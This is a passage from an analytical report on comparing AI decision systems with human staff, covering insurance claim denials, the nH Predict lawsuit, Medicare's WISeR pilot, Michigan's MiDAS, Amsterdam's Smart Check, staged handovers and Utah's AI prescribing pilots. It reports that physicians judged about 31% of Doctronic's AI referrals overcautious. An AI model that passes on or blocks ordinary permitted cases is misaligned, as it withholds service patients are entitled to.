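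No care is a fairer comparison for a medical chatbot, because some people use one at night or in places where they can't reach a doctor. Even then, the chatbot has to improve on what people would otherwise do, such as search online, ask a relative or go to hospital anyway. Bean and colleagues made this comparison by letting their control group use any source they liked, and the language models of the time gave people no advantage. Repeating the study with current models and with real patients who have no doctor to call would show whether that is still true.

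## Insurance and benefit claims

A patient may get no treatment until an insurer agrees to pay for it. Insurers and benefits offices now use AI to help decide claims, and some let it settle simple ones alone. The written records of AI and staff decisions can be compared, but they rarely show whether a refusal was right, and a wrong refusal can save money for the organisation that made it.

### From intake to appeal

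Suppose a storm damages a roof and cuts the power, and the owner claims £3,000 for repairs and £400 for spoiled food. AI could replace a person at almost every step in handling the claim.

| Step | What AI can do in place of a person | How an error may come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Read the form, receipts and letters | Someone compares the file with the original documents |
| Coverage check | Match the loss to the policy terms | The owner or a second reader disputes the reading |
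| Damage assessment | Estimate repair costs from photographs | The builder's bill is higher |
| Fraud check | Flag claims that resemble past fraud | An investigator looks into the flagged claim |
| Approval | Pay the claim | An auditor checks a sample of paid claims |
| Denial | Refuse all or part of the claim | The owner appeals |
| Appeal | Summarise the file or recommend an answer | An outside reviewer or a court disagrees |

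Errors at the early steps carry through to later ones. If the software misreads the date of the storm as a day before the policy began, an employee who trusts the file will refuse the claim. The insurer could truthfully say a person made the decision, even though the software caused the error. Small error rates also add up. If each of the first four steps is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, only 89% of claims reach the decision without a mistake.

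### Why approval and denial need different evidence

When a system wrongly approves a claim, the insurer loses the money, and it can find out how often this happens by auditing a random sample of paid claims. Suppose it receives 10,000 food claims averaging £200, of which 3% are invalid. Paying them all unchecked would waste £60,000, while having an employee check each one at £15 would cost £150,000. The insurer can sensibly automate these payments without evidence that AI judges claims better than the staff do. It only has to know that the waste is small and keep auditing, because more people may send invalid claims once they learn that nobody checks them before payment. Checking every claim becomes worthwhile here when more than 7.5% are invalid.

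A wrong denial harms the claimant rather than the insurer, and the harm can be much greater than the sum involved. A patient who loses two weeks of rehabilitation may never walk properly again. The insurer's satisfaction with the system is poor evidence that it outperforms staff, because the insurer gains from these errors. To justify automatic denial, the insurer needs to know how often the system and the staff each refuse valid claims, as judged by reviewers with no stake in the answer. Some US states require a human reviewer before an insurer denies care, partly because a wrong denial can do more harm than a wrong approval.

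Some approvals are partial denials, such as paying £1,800 towards a £3,000 roof claim. An insurer that uses AI "only to approve" should therefore also count underpayments.

Automating only the approvals also changes which claims the staff see. If the staff used to deny 80 of every 1,000 claims and the system now pays 700 of the valid ones, the staff will deny 80 of the remaining 300. Their denial rate rises from 8% to 27% even though they decide each claim as before. They may also come to treat claims the system did not approve as suspect, and therefore deny more of them.

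### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Appeal results don't measure how often an AI system wrongly denies claims, because they cover only the denials that claimants appeal. This is another case of selective labels. Suppose a system denies 1,000 claims, claimants appeal 110 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 90. Critics might cite the 82% of appeals that succeeded as the system's error rate, while the insurer might cite the 9% of all denials that were reversed. But nobody has checked the other 890 denials, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

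Claimants with strong cases, a helpful doctor or a lot of money at stake are probably more likely to appeal, while people who are very ill may give up. Appealed decisions are therefore not a random sample, and a comparison of overturn rates can favour the less accurate of the AI system and the human reviewers.

| | AI system | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Denials that claimants appealed | 110 | 200 |
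| Denials reversed on appeal | 90 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 82% | 50% |
| Wrong denials that nobody appealed | 30 | 200 |
| All wrong denials | 120 (12%) | 300 (30%) |

The system has the worse overturn rate but makes less than half as many wrong denials. The insurer can't see this because it doesn't know the figures in the last two rows. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. The claimant may have since supplied a missing document, in which case the original file supported the denial even though it was wrong about the facts.

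The invented figures are close to those for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. About a quarter of these were partial denials, such as approving ten of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they appealed. These reversals number about 380,000, or 9% of all denials, while about 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

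Overturn rates also depend on how appeals work. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, only 28.7% of first-level appeals against prior authorisation denials succeeded in 2022. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review appeals more carefully. Traditional Medicare's low overturn rate therefore doesn't mean that its first decisions were better.

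Denial rates can mislead. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of prior authorization requests and Elevance denied 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance received 3.0, so each denied roughly 130 requests per 1,000 members. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring prior authorization for routine treatments that it nearly always approves.

The newest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026), show that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures cover only the largest insurers, leave out urgent requests and weight each company by its enrolment, so they don't show whether denials have become more common since 2024. Insurers don't have to report which decisions involved AI, so neither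 year's figures include a human baseline.

An older audit shows that the share of appealed denials that are overturned can be much higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. In 2022 the inspector general published a review of a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and coding experts reviewed the files and found that 13% of the denied requests (with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points) met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

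### Blind re-decision of a random sample

The inspector general's method can be extended to compare AI with staff. The insurer randomly assigns claims to the system or the staff, then draws random samples of each side's denials and approvals. Two experienced reviewers decide each sampled claim without seeing the earlier decision, who made it or whether the claimant appealed, and a third settles any disagreement. They need the original documents because the AI's summary may contain the error they are looking for. For some claims they should also phone the claimant, because the file will lack any information the system failed to ask for.

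Suppose each side has decided 10,000 claims, and the reviewers re-decide 400 denials and 400 approvals from each.

| | AI system | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong denials in the sample | 12% | 8% |
| Estimated wrong denials | 120 | 96 |
| Approvals | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| Wrong approvals in the sample | 2% | 4% |
| Estimated wrong approvals | 180 | 352 |
| Estimated errors in total | 300 | 448 |

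The system seems to make a third fewer errors overall but to deny more valid claims. An insurer that published only the total would report a gain for itself and omit a possible loss for its customers. Even 1,600 files would be too few to establish either difference, because the margins of error are about 45 for the difference in wrong denials and about 210 for wrong approvals.

A shadow test needs fewer reviews, because the reviewers can focus on the claims that the system and the staff decide differently. If the two disagree on 700 of 10,000 claims, and the reviewers side with the system on 400 and the staff on 300, the system made 100 fewer errors, with a margin of error of about 50. The insurer should still have reviewers check a sample of the claims on which the two agree, because it can't estimate either side's overall error rate from the disagreements alone.

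### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute about AI and denied care concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. naviHealth, now part of UnitedHealth Group, has used it for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members since July 2019. In November 2023 patients' families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

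News reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 patients with denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversal rate doesn't measure how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

The company denies that the software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who make every denial on medical grounds and, the company says, don't rely on nH Predict to do so. The coordinators use the software to plan patients' discharge and to help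 choose when to review whether a stay is still necessary.

On this account, nH Predict does not replace the people who deny care. It could still affect denials, since a patient reviewed on day 15 may lose coverage earlier than one reviewed on day 25. Potter also cites reporting on internal documents that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, a doctor's signature on a denial would be weak evidence of independent human judgement.

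No court has yet decided which account is correct. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract, which depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The March 2026 *Order* of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017, including records on how it evaluates and pays the staff involved. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the company must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

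Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. The two sides are arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wants to add late.

The case may end without anyone measuring accuracy. A jury could find that the company broke or kept its promise regardless of how many denials were medically wrong. One measure of damages in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) is the amount that members overpaid for insurance without the promised review, which also doesn't depend on whether the denials were medically right. The court also refused to order the release of the software's data, rules and source code. The documents from before July 2019 may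 be more useful. If they include complete case files, independent doctors could re-decide a random sample of denials from before and after the company adopted nH Predict, which would provide the first real human baseline.

#### The Senate report on denial rates

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care, the care patients need after a hospital stay. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorisation requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Unlike the 90% figure, these rates come from an official investigation, and the court cited the report when it ordered the company to produce the older documents.

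The finding covers how often the insurer refused care, not how often it was wrong to. A denial rate can double because a new process rejects valid requests or because the old one approved too many. naviHealth also took over the reviews in the same month that it began using nH Predict for these members, so its staff and policies may have caused some of the change. Insurers could pause prior authorisation during the pandemic, so 2020 may be a poor baseline. The category also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the software. The increase is still a good reason to examine the denials themselves.

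### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since January 2026, traditional Medicare has required doctors in six states to request approval for more than a dozen treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Technology companies review the requests under a pilot called WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. A clinician must review every denial.

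The first study of the pilot's effects, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October. It compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*). Relative to other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted treatments by about 20%. Treatments that officials had planned to include but then left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

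It is unknown whether the drop in use was an improvement. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Levin-Scherz, a doctor who writes for employers, regards the treatments as low-value care, though some patients might benefit from them. Patients who avoid a useless injection also avoid its side effects, so fewer treatments may be good for patients as well as for the budget.

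The study also can't show that AI reviews requests better than people do. The other states didn't require prior authorisation for these treatments, so the comparison was with no review. Human reviewers or the extra paperwork might have produced the same fall. Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor, told Medicare before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. If the number of treatments fell there too, neither AI nor human denials can have been the main reason at first. The effect faded between the first quarter and the second, perhaps because doctors learned how to apply.

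Figures from Texas are closer to a comparison of software with doctors. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on the first submission, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved immediately. If the software had denied all 38, it would have refused many requests that a doctor considered valid. But the contractor may have designed it to approve the clear cases and pass on the rest, in which case the physicians were not correcting errors. Some of the requesting doctors may also have sent in missing records before the review.

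Other evidence comes from government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the limit was three days. Medicare wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing letters or other failures, and told Virtix that its denial patterns raised questions. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson points out that these letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. Several contractors blamed the rushed start. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous", but complaints, like appeals, come from a self-selected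 group.

The way Medicare pays the contractors makes independent checks especially important. Contractors earn a share of the savings from requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and they lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal. They therefore earn as much from a wrong denial that nobody appeals as from a correct one. Medicare also lowers payments to contractors that score poorly for accuracy and timeliness, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5% to 10%.

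Medicare could get a human baseline fairly easily. It already has regional contractors review other treatments, and it pays them the cost of the reviews instead of a share of the savings. It could send them a random tenth of WISeR requests, then have independent doctors make their own decisions on a sample of those requests and a sample of the rest. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, so there is time to do this.

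### Speed, consistency and human error

Insurers have a reasonable case for automation, starting with speed. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, acknowledge that faster review can get patients care sooner, but they also raise concerns about inappropriate denials. KFF found that in 2025 the median reply to a standard Medicare Advantage request took about one day, when the legal limit was 14. KFF thinks technology probably explains part of this. However, the median doesn't show how long the slowest replies took, and in a KFF poll 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed care, treatment or medication in the past two years.

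Property insurers have published some of the largest reported gains in speed. In 2025, Allianz introduced a system called Nemo in Australia for claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in power cuts. Seven AI agents take under five minutes to check details such as the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, and an employee then makes the final decision. Allianz reports that the time to process and settle these claims fell by 80%.

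Allianz's result has a human baseline, which is the time claims took before Nemo. But that time depends heavily on the queue after a storm, so a quiet season could account for some of the improvement. The result also doesn't show whether Nemo's recommendations are more accurate than the staff's. This may hardly matter for small food claims, since the customer probably values a quick payment and the insurer risks little. The same evidence would not justify letting the system refuse a large claim, such as one for a house fire.

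The British insurer Aviva uses more than 80 AI models in its claims work. McKinsey, which advised Aviva, reports that the time needed to assess liability in complex cases fell by 23 days, routing accuracy improved by 30% and complaints fell by 65%. Aviva saved more than £60 million in 2024. The fall in complaints suggests that customers benefited too, but this is a before-and-after comparison of a whole programme, and staff still handle many of the claims. The routing figure is also ambiguous. If accuracy was 70% at the start, for example, a 30% improvement could mean 91% if accuracy rose by 30%, or 79% if errors fell by 30%. None of these figures compares decisions to pay or refuse claims with a human baseline.

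The insurers' strongest argument may be that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an experiment in which an insurer's claims adjusters independently valued the same cases. The typical difference between two adjusters was 43% of their average, equivalent to one valuing a claim at £7,850 and the other at £12,150. At least one of them must have been badly wrong, and the customer's payment depended on which adjuster happened to handle the claim.

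The inspector general's audit found that 18% of the payment requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied met the rules. It attributed most of these denials to human error in manual reviews, such as overlooking a document, and to computer systems that insurers had set up wrongly or failed to update. Software that reads every page could prevent such human errors, but a system error can affect every similar claim until somebody notices.

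Consistency is therefore valuable only if the decisions are also accurate. Software that undervalues every roof by 20% is perfectly consistent.

### Michigan's MiDAS

An automated system that consistently makes the same error can do a lot of damage, as one did at Michigan's unemployment agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and, in many cases, to find people guilty without any human decision. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was much simpler than current AI. One rule spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and could treat a failure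 to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalties were up to four times the disputed benefits.

Appeals would have been a very unreliable measure of the error rate because many people never saw the accusation. The state eventually reviewed the decisions themselves.

| | Decisions | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

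The second row is not a proper human baseline because the employees worked on cases that MiDAS had flagged, which may have differed from the cases it decided alone. The lower error rate suggests that human involvement helped, but employees still wrongly accused thousands of people. A sample of the agency's fraud decisions from before MiDAS would have been a fairer baseline. Re-deciding even a few hundred cases in the first month would have revealed an error rate of 85%. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

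### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its algorithm, Smart Check, against people before relying on it. The algorithm was meant to identify which welfare applications deserved an investigation, a choice caseworkers normally made. It scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and past claims, but not nationality, gender or age. It could not refuse a payment. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* (2025) described the project in detail.

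The city hoped that Smart Check would lead to fewer and better-targeted investigations and treat applicants more fairly. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. It did not use nationality, but other characteristics can be related to nationality. The developers reduced this bias by changing the weights given to past cases in the training data. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications, which caseworkers also screened.

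In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with problems. The city had corrected the algorithm's bias on past cases, but on new ones it was biased in a different way, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The city had promised an improvement on its existing process and found no evidence of one in the pilot, so it abandoned the project that November and left its caseworkers to decide whom to flag.

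Some officials and developers had worked on Smart Check for years and had followed much of the usual advice on responsible AI, including outside review and tests for bias. Without the caseworkers' results for comparison, they might have concluded that the system needed only another adjustment. The pilot was small, so it can't rule out a modest advantage for either the algorithm or the caseworkers, and a newer model might do better. A repeat should investigate a random sample of the applications that neither flagged, to find out how many problems both miss.

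## Handing work over in stages and knowing when to stop

Amsterdam kept its caseworkers because Smart Check failed its pilot. A system that passes still needs monitoring, because the result applies only to the version, customers and period tested. The supplier may change the model, and customers may change too, for example when fraudsters learn which messages get a refund. Once the staff have left, nobody can measure how well they would have done. If repeat contacts then rise from 20% to 23%, the manager can't tell whether the system has got worse or whether a confusing new bill would have caused the same rise with human staff.

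An employer can limit these risks by handing over the work gradually, leaving some of it with people permanently, and deciding in advance what would make it take the work back.

### The order of a handover

Suppose the help desk receives 1,000 contacts a day, and 20% of the customers served by staff return about the same problem within seven days. At every live stage, the AI system serves a randomly chosen group of customers.

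| Stage | Share handled by the system | Length | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | None | 2 weeks | Blind graders find its replies no worse than the staff's and none dangerous |
| Small live share | 5% | 2 weeks | Rules out a rise in repeat contacts of 5 points |
| Wider share | 20% | 2 weeks | Rules out a rise of 3 points |
| Half | 50% | 17 days | Rules out a rise of 2 points |
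| Human holdout | 95% | Permanent | None, but written rules for reversal apply |

Each of the three live tests needs an extra week to count customers who come back late, so the desk reaches the last stage after about 80 days. The early margins are wide because 700 contacts are too few to rule out a small loss. The 700-contact stage is meant to catch large failures while few customers are affected. If the system raised the repeat-contact rate by ten percentage points, 70 more customers would come back during those two weeks, compared with 1,400 if it had taken over the whole desk.

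The gates depend on results, so a launch date the manager has promised to the board should not override them. The gates will sometimes stop a good system. A system exactly as good as the staff has about a 90% chance of passing each live gate, so about a 73% chance of passing all three at the first attempt. The plan should include a rule for whether a near miss leads to one longer test or ends the project.

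### How long a holdout takes to reveal a decline

A human holdout is a random share of cases that people keep handling after the handover. Here it is 5%, or 50 contacts a day, about as many as one of the desk's twenty employees handles. Several employees should share these contacts, because otherwise the baseline would measure one person's skill. They can spend the rest of their time on the cases the system refers to people.

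Suppose an update raises the system's repeat rate to 23% while the staff's stays at 20%. With the error rate and power used for the earlier tests, the number of staff contacts needed to detect the difference is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 19) / 0.03²

or about 2,000. The 19 is there because the system handles 19 contacts for every one the staff handle. Collecting 2,000 takes 40 days, and counting the last returns takes another week, so the desk needs nearly seven weeks.

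| Share kept by staff | Weeks to detect a 3-point rise | Extra repeat contacts by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 5,800 |
| 2% | 15 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 7 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 4 | 760 |
| 20% | 3 | 450 |

With a 5% holdout, a desk that gets only 100 contacts a day would need more than a year to detect a small decline, so it should hold out a larger share or accept that it will notice only large declines.

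A holdout measures only the difference between the system and the staff. If the remaining employees get worse through lack of practice, the system may seem to match them even as both serve customers worse than before. The desk should therefore also track the repeat rate separately for the system and the staff, and give the staff the original test batch again every year or so.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

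Few managers would wait seven weeks without looking at the results. Suppose the system is as good as the staff, and the manager tests each day's figures separately. The staff serve only 50 customers a day, so the daily repeat rate among those customers can vary by chance between about 9% and 31%. If each day's test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 40 days is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%. Testing the running total every day instead lowers this to about 15%, because most of the data stay the same from one day to the next, but that is still six times the rate the manager intended.

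Looking every day for a pass has the opposite effect, because it promotes too many weak systems.

The simplest correction is to fix the number of checks and divide the error rate between them. With six checks ten days apart, each is allowed a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. Detecting a three-point rise then takes about 2,900 staff contacts, or 58 days instead of 40. Larger rises show up sooner, and a ten-point rise would almost certainly trigger the alarm at the first check. The manager can still watch the daily figures for breakdowns, and one dangerous reply is reason enough to pause the system.

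Even with this correction, repeating the 60-day cycle for a year gives a 14% chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the staff's share should therefore rise to 20% for a new test, which takes about three weeks at that share, before anyone decides whether to end the handover.

### Whether a holdout is fair to customers

If the system is better than the staff, a holdout gives some customers worse service only so that the employer can keep measuring. For example, if the system's repeat rate is three percentage points lower than the staff's, a 5% holdout causes about 550 avoidable repeat contacts a year.

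The employer knows only that the system was better when it last checked, and customers also lose if that stops being true. Suppose the system fell three points below the staff's level. Without a holdout, the decline would go unnoticed for six months and cause about 5,500 extra repeat contacts. With a 5% holdout, the employer would notice it in seven weeks, after about 1,300. On these assumptions, the holdout benefits customers overall if the chance of such a decline is more than about 13% a year. The chance seems likely to be higher than that for a system whose supplier updates it every few months.

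The reply is weaker when errors can kill. If a triage system clearly misses fewer strokes than nurses do, a hospital can't justify sending random patients to the nurses alone. It can instead have nurses assess a random sample of patients without seeing the system's answer, then act on whichever assessment is more urgent. The hospital can still compare the nurses' decisions with the system's, but it can't measure how patients would have fared under the nurses' care alone. A help desk can make a smaller concession by letting customers leave the holdout on request, provided it still counts them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

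### Rules for reversal and the cost of lost skill

Rules for reversal should name the result that triggers a reversal, the person who decides, the deadline and the people who will take back the work. Returning to the previous version of the system is often the quickest remedy, if the contract allows it. When that isn't possible, the desk needs employees who can take over, so it shouldn't dismiss anyone before the system has passed the 50% stage, and should then reduce the team gradually. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its job cuts within weeks of announcing them, but an employer whose staff left a year ago has fewer options.

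Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* reported in June 2026 that Ford was having to bring people back after quality problems. Cars can develop faults for many reasons, so the return doesn't measure how well AI did the engineers' work, but it suggests that Ford still needed experience it had let go. A company in that position depends on former employees being available and willing to return.

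If they aren't, reversal can make the service worse at first. Suppose the desk's system has declined to solving 78% of contacts, the experienced staff used to solve 87.5%, and new recruits solve 74% in their first month. If the recruits improve steadily to 90% over a year, they will need about three months to match the system and ten to match the old staff. Recruitment also takes time, and the people who would have trained the newcomers have gone. A holdout shared among several employees preserves some of that skill, which is a reason to have one even where the statistics are weak.

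### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a staged handover in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI services. Since January 2026 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system checks pharmacy records, asks questions, including about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

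The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a second renewal pilot, run by Legion, has similar phases and covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In October the state went further and let Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's stages.

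| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approves every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every prescription after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Nolla's patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, upload photographs of their face and check in weekly. The AI can choose only treatments applied to the skin. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would make it slightly longer. He also says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Nolla seems to have published no results from the pilot so far.

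#### Results from the renewal pilot

In May, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information for the other 9%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. Overall, the physicians agreed with the AI on about 85% of requests. They would have agreed with a rule that renewed every prescription on about 74%.

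A second physician reviewed the disputed recommendations, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate. That figure is generous, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can only raise it. The second physicians accepted about six of every nine disputed renewals. If they had reviewed every renewal and disputed nine in every 100, as the first physicians did, they would have disputed about six of the 91 that the first physicians accepted. Both physicians would then have accepted only about 85%.

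By the same reasoning, two physicians would agree on about 88% of these renewals. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. The 88% figure also casts doubt on Legion's gates, which require over 98% agreement in the first phase and over 99% in the second. An ordinary physician would fail them if physicians reviewing psychiatric renewals agree no more often than Doctronic's physicians did.

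There is less evidence on safety. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents, and no disagreement with a physician that carried more than minor-to-moderate risk. But even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards largely protected typical users. The state later removed one drug from the list.

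Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months, which suggests that the state was not rushing it. However, physicians may review less of the next phase than planned. The agreement requires them to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often it agrees with physicians, but its benchmarks set no figure that the company has to reach.

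#### A check by doctors, not a comparison with them

These phases check the AI's work against physicians' opinions. To compare the AI with physicians, the state would need a group of similar patients whose renewals physicians handled in the usual way, and the published plan doesn't include one.

Agreement is a weak substitute. The physicians review the AI's recommendation using information the AI gathered, so they may overlook a question it failed to ask. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers noticed half of the errors, agreement would be 95%. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The state has also postponed most measures of benefit to later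 phases, when fewer physicians will be checking the cases.

A proper comparison might well favour the AI. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers the value of giving the AI a patient's full health record, relative to the information doctors ordinarily have when they decide renewals. A system that asks every patient about side effects could outperform a busy clinic, even if careful reviewers sometimes disagree with it. To test this, the state could randomly send a tenth of applicants to their usual doctor, have independent physicians judge both sets of decisions blind, and follow all the patients for 90 days to count side effects and missed doses.

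In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the agency that licenses the state's doctors, recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, partly because the state had not consulted the board. Eleven of its 14 members signed the recommendation. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every decision. That answers the concern about the first phase but not about the later ones. A draft law the state posted in November, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of each output before it reaches the patient. By that definition, the second and third phases have no meaningful review.

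### Evidence from outdated models

Approval at one stage can also remain in place after the system has changed. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the original tool did.

Published research is often out of date before an employer reads it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models. It ranked the models on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. In the 12,668 papers it could score, the tested models were a median of 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7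 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers who gave dates may also have chosen models more carefully, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

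Age is one reason for the gap. Another is that researchers often test a cheaper model when the same company offers a stronger one. Papers also omit settings that affect the results, a problem the index can't measure. Only 21.2% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they warn that how far a tested model trails the best one doesn't show how far a paper's findings are from the truth.

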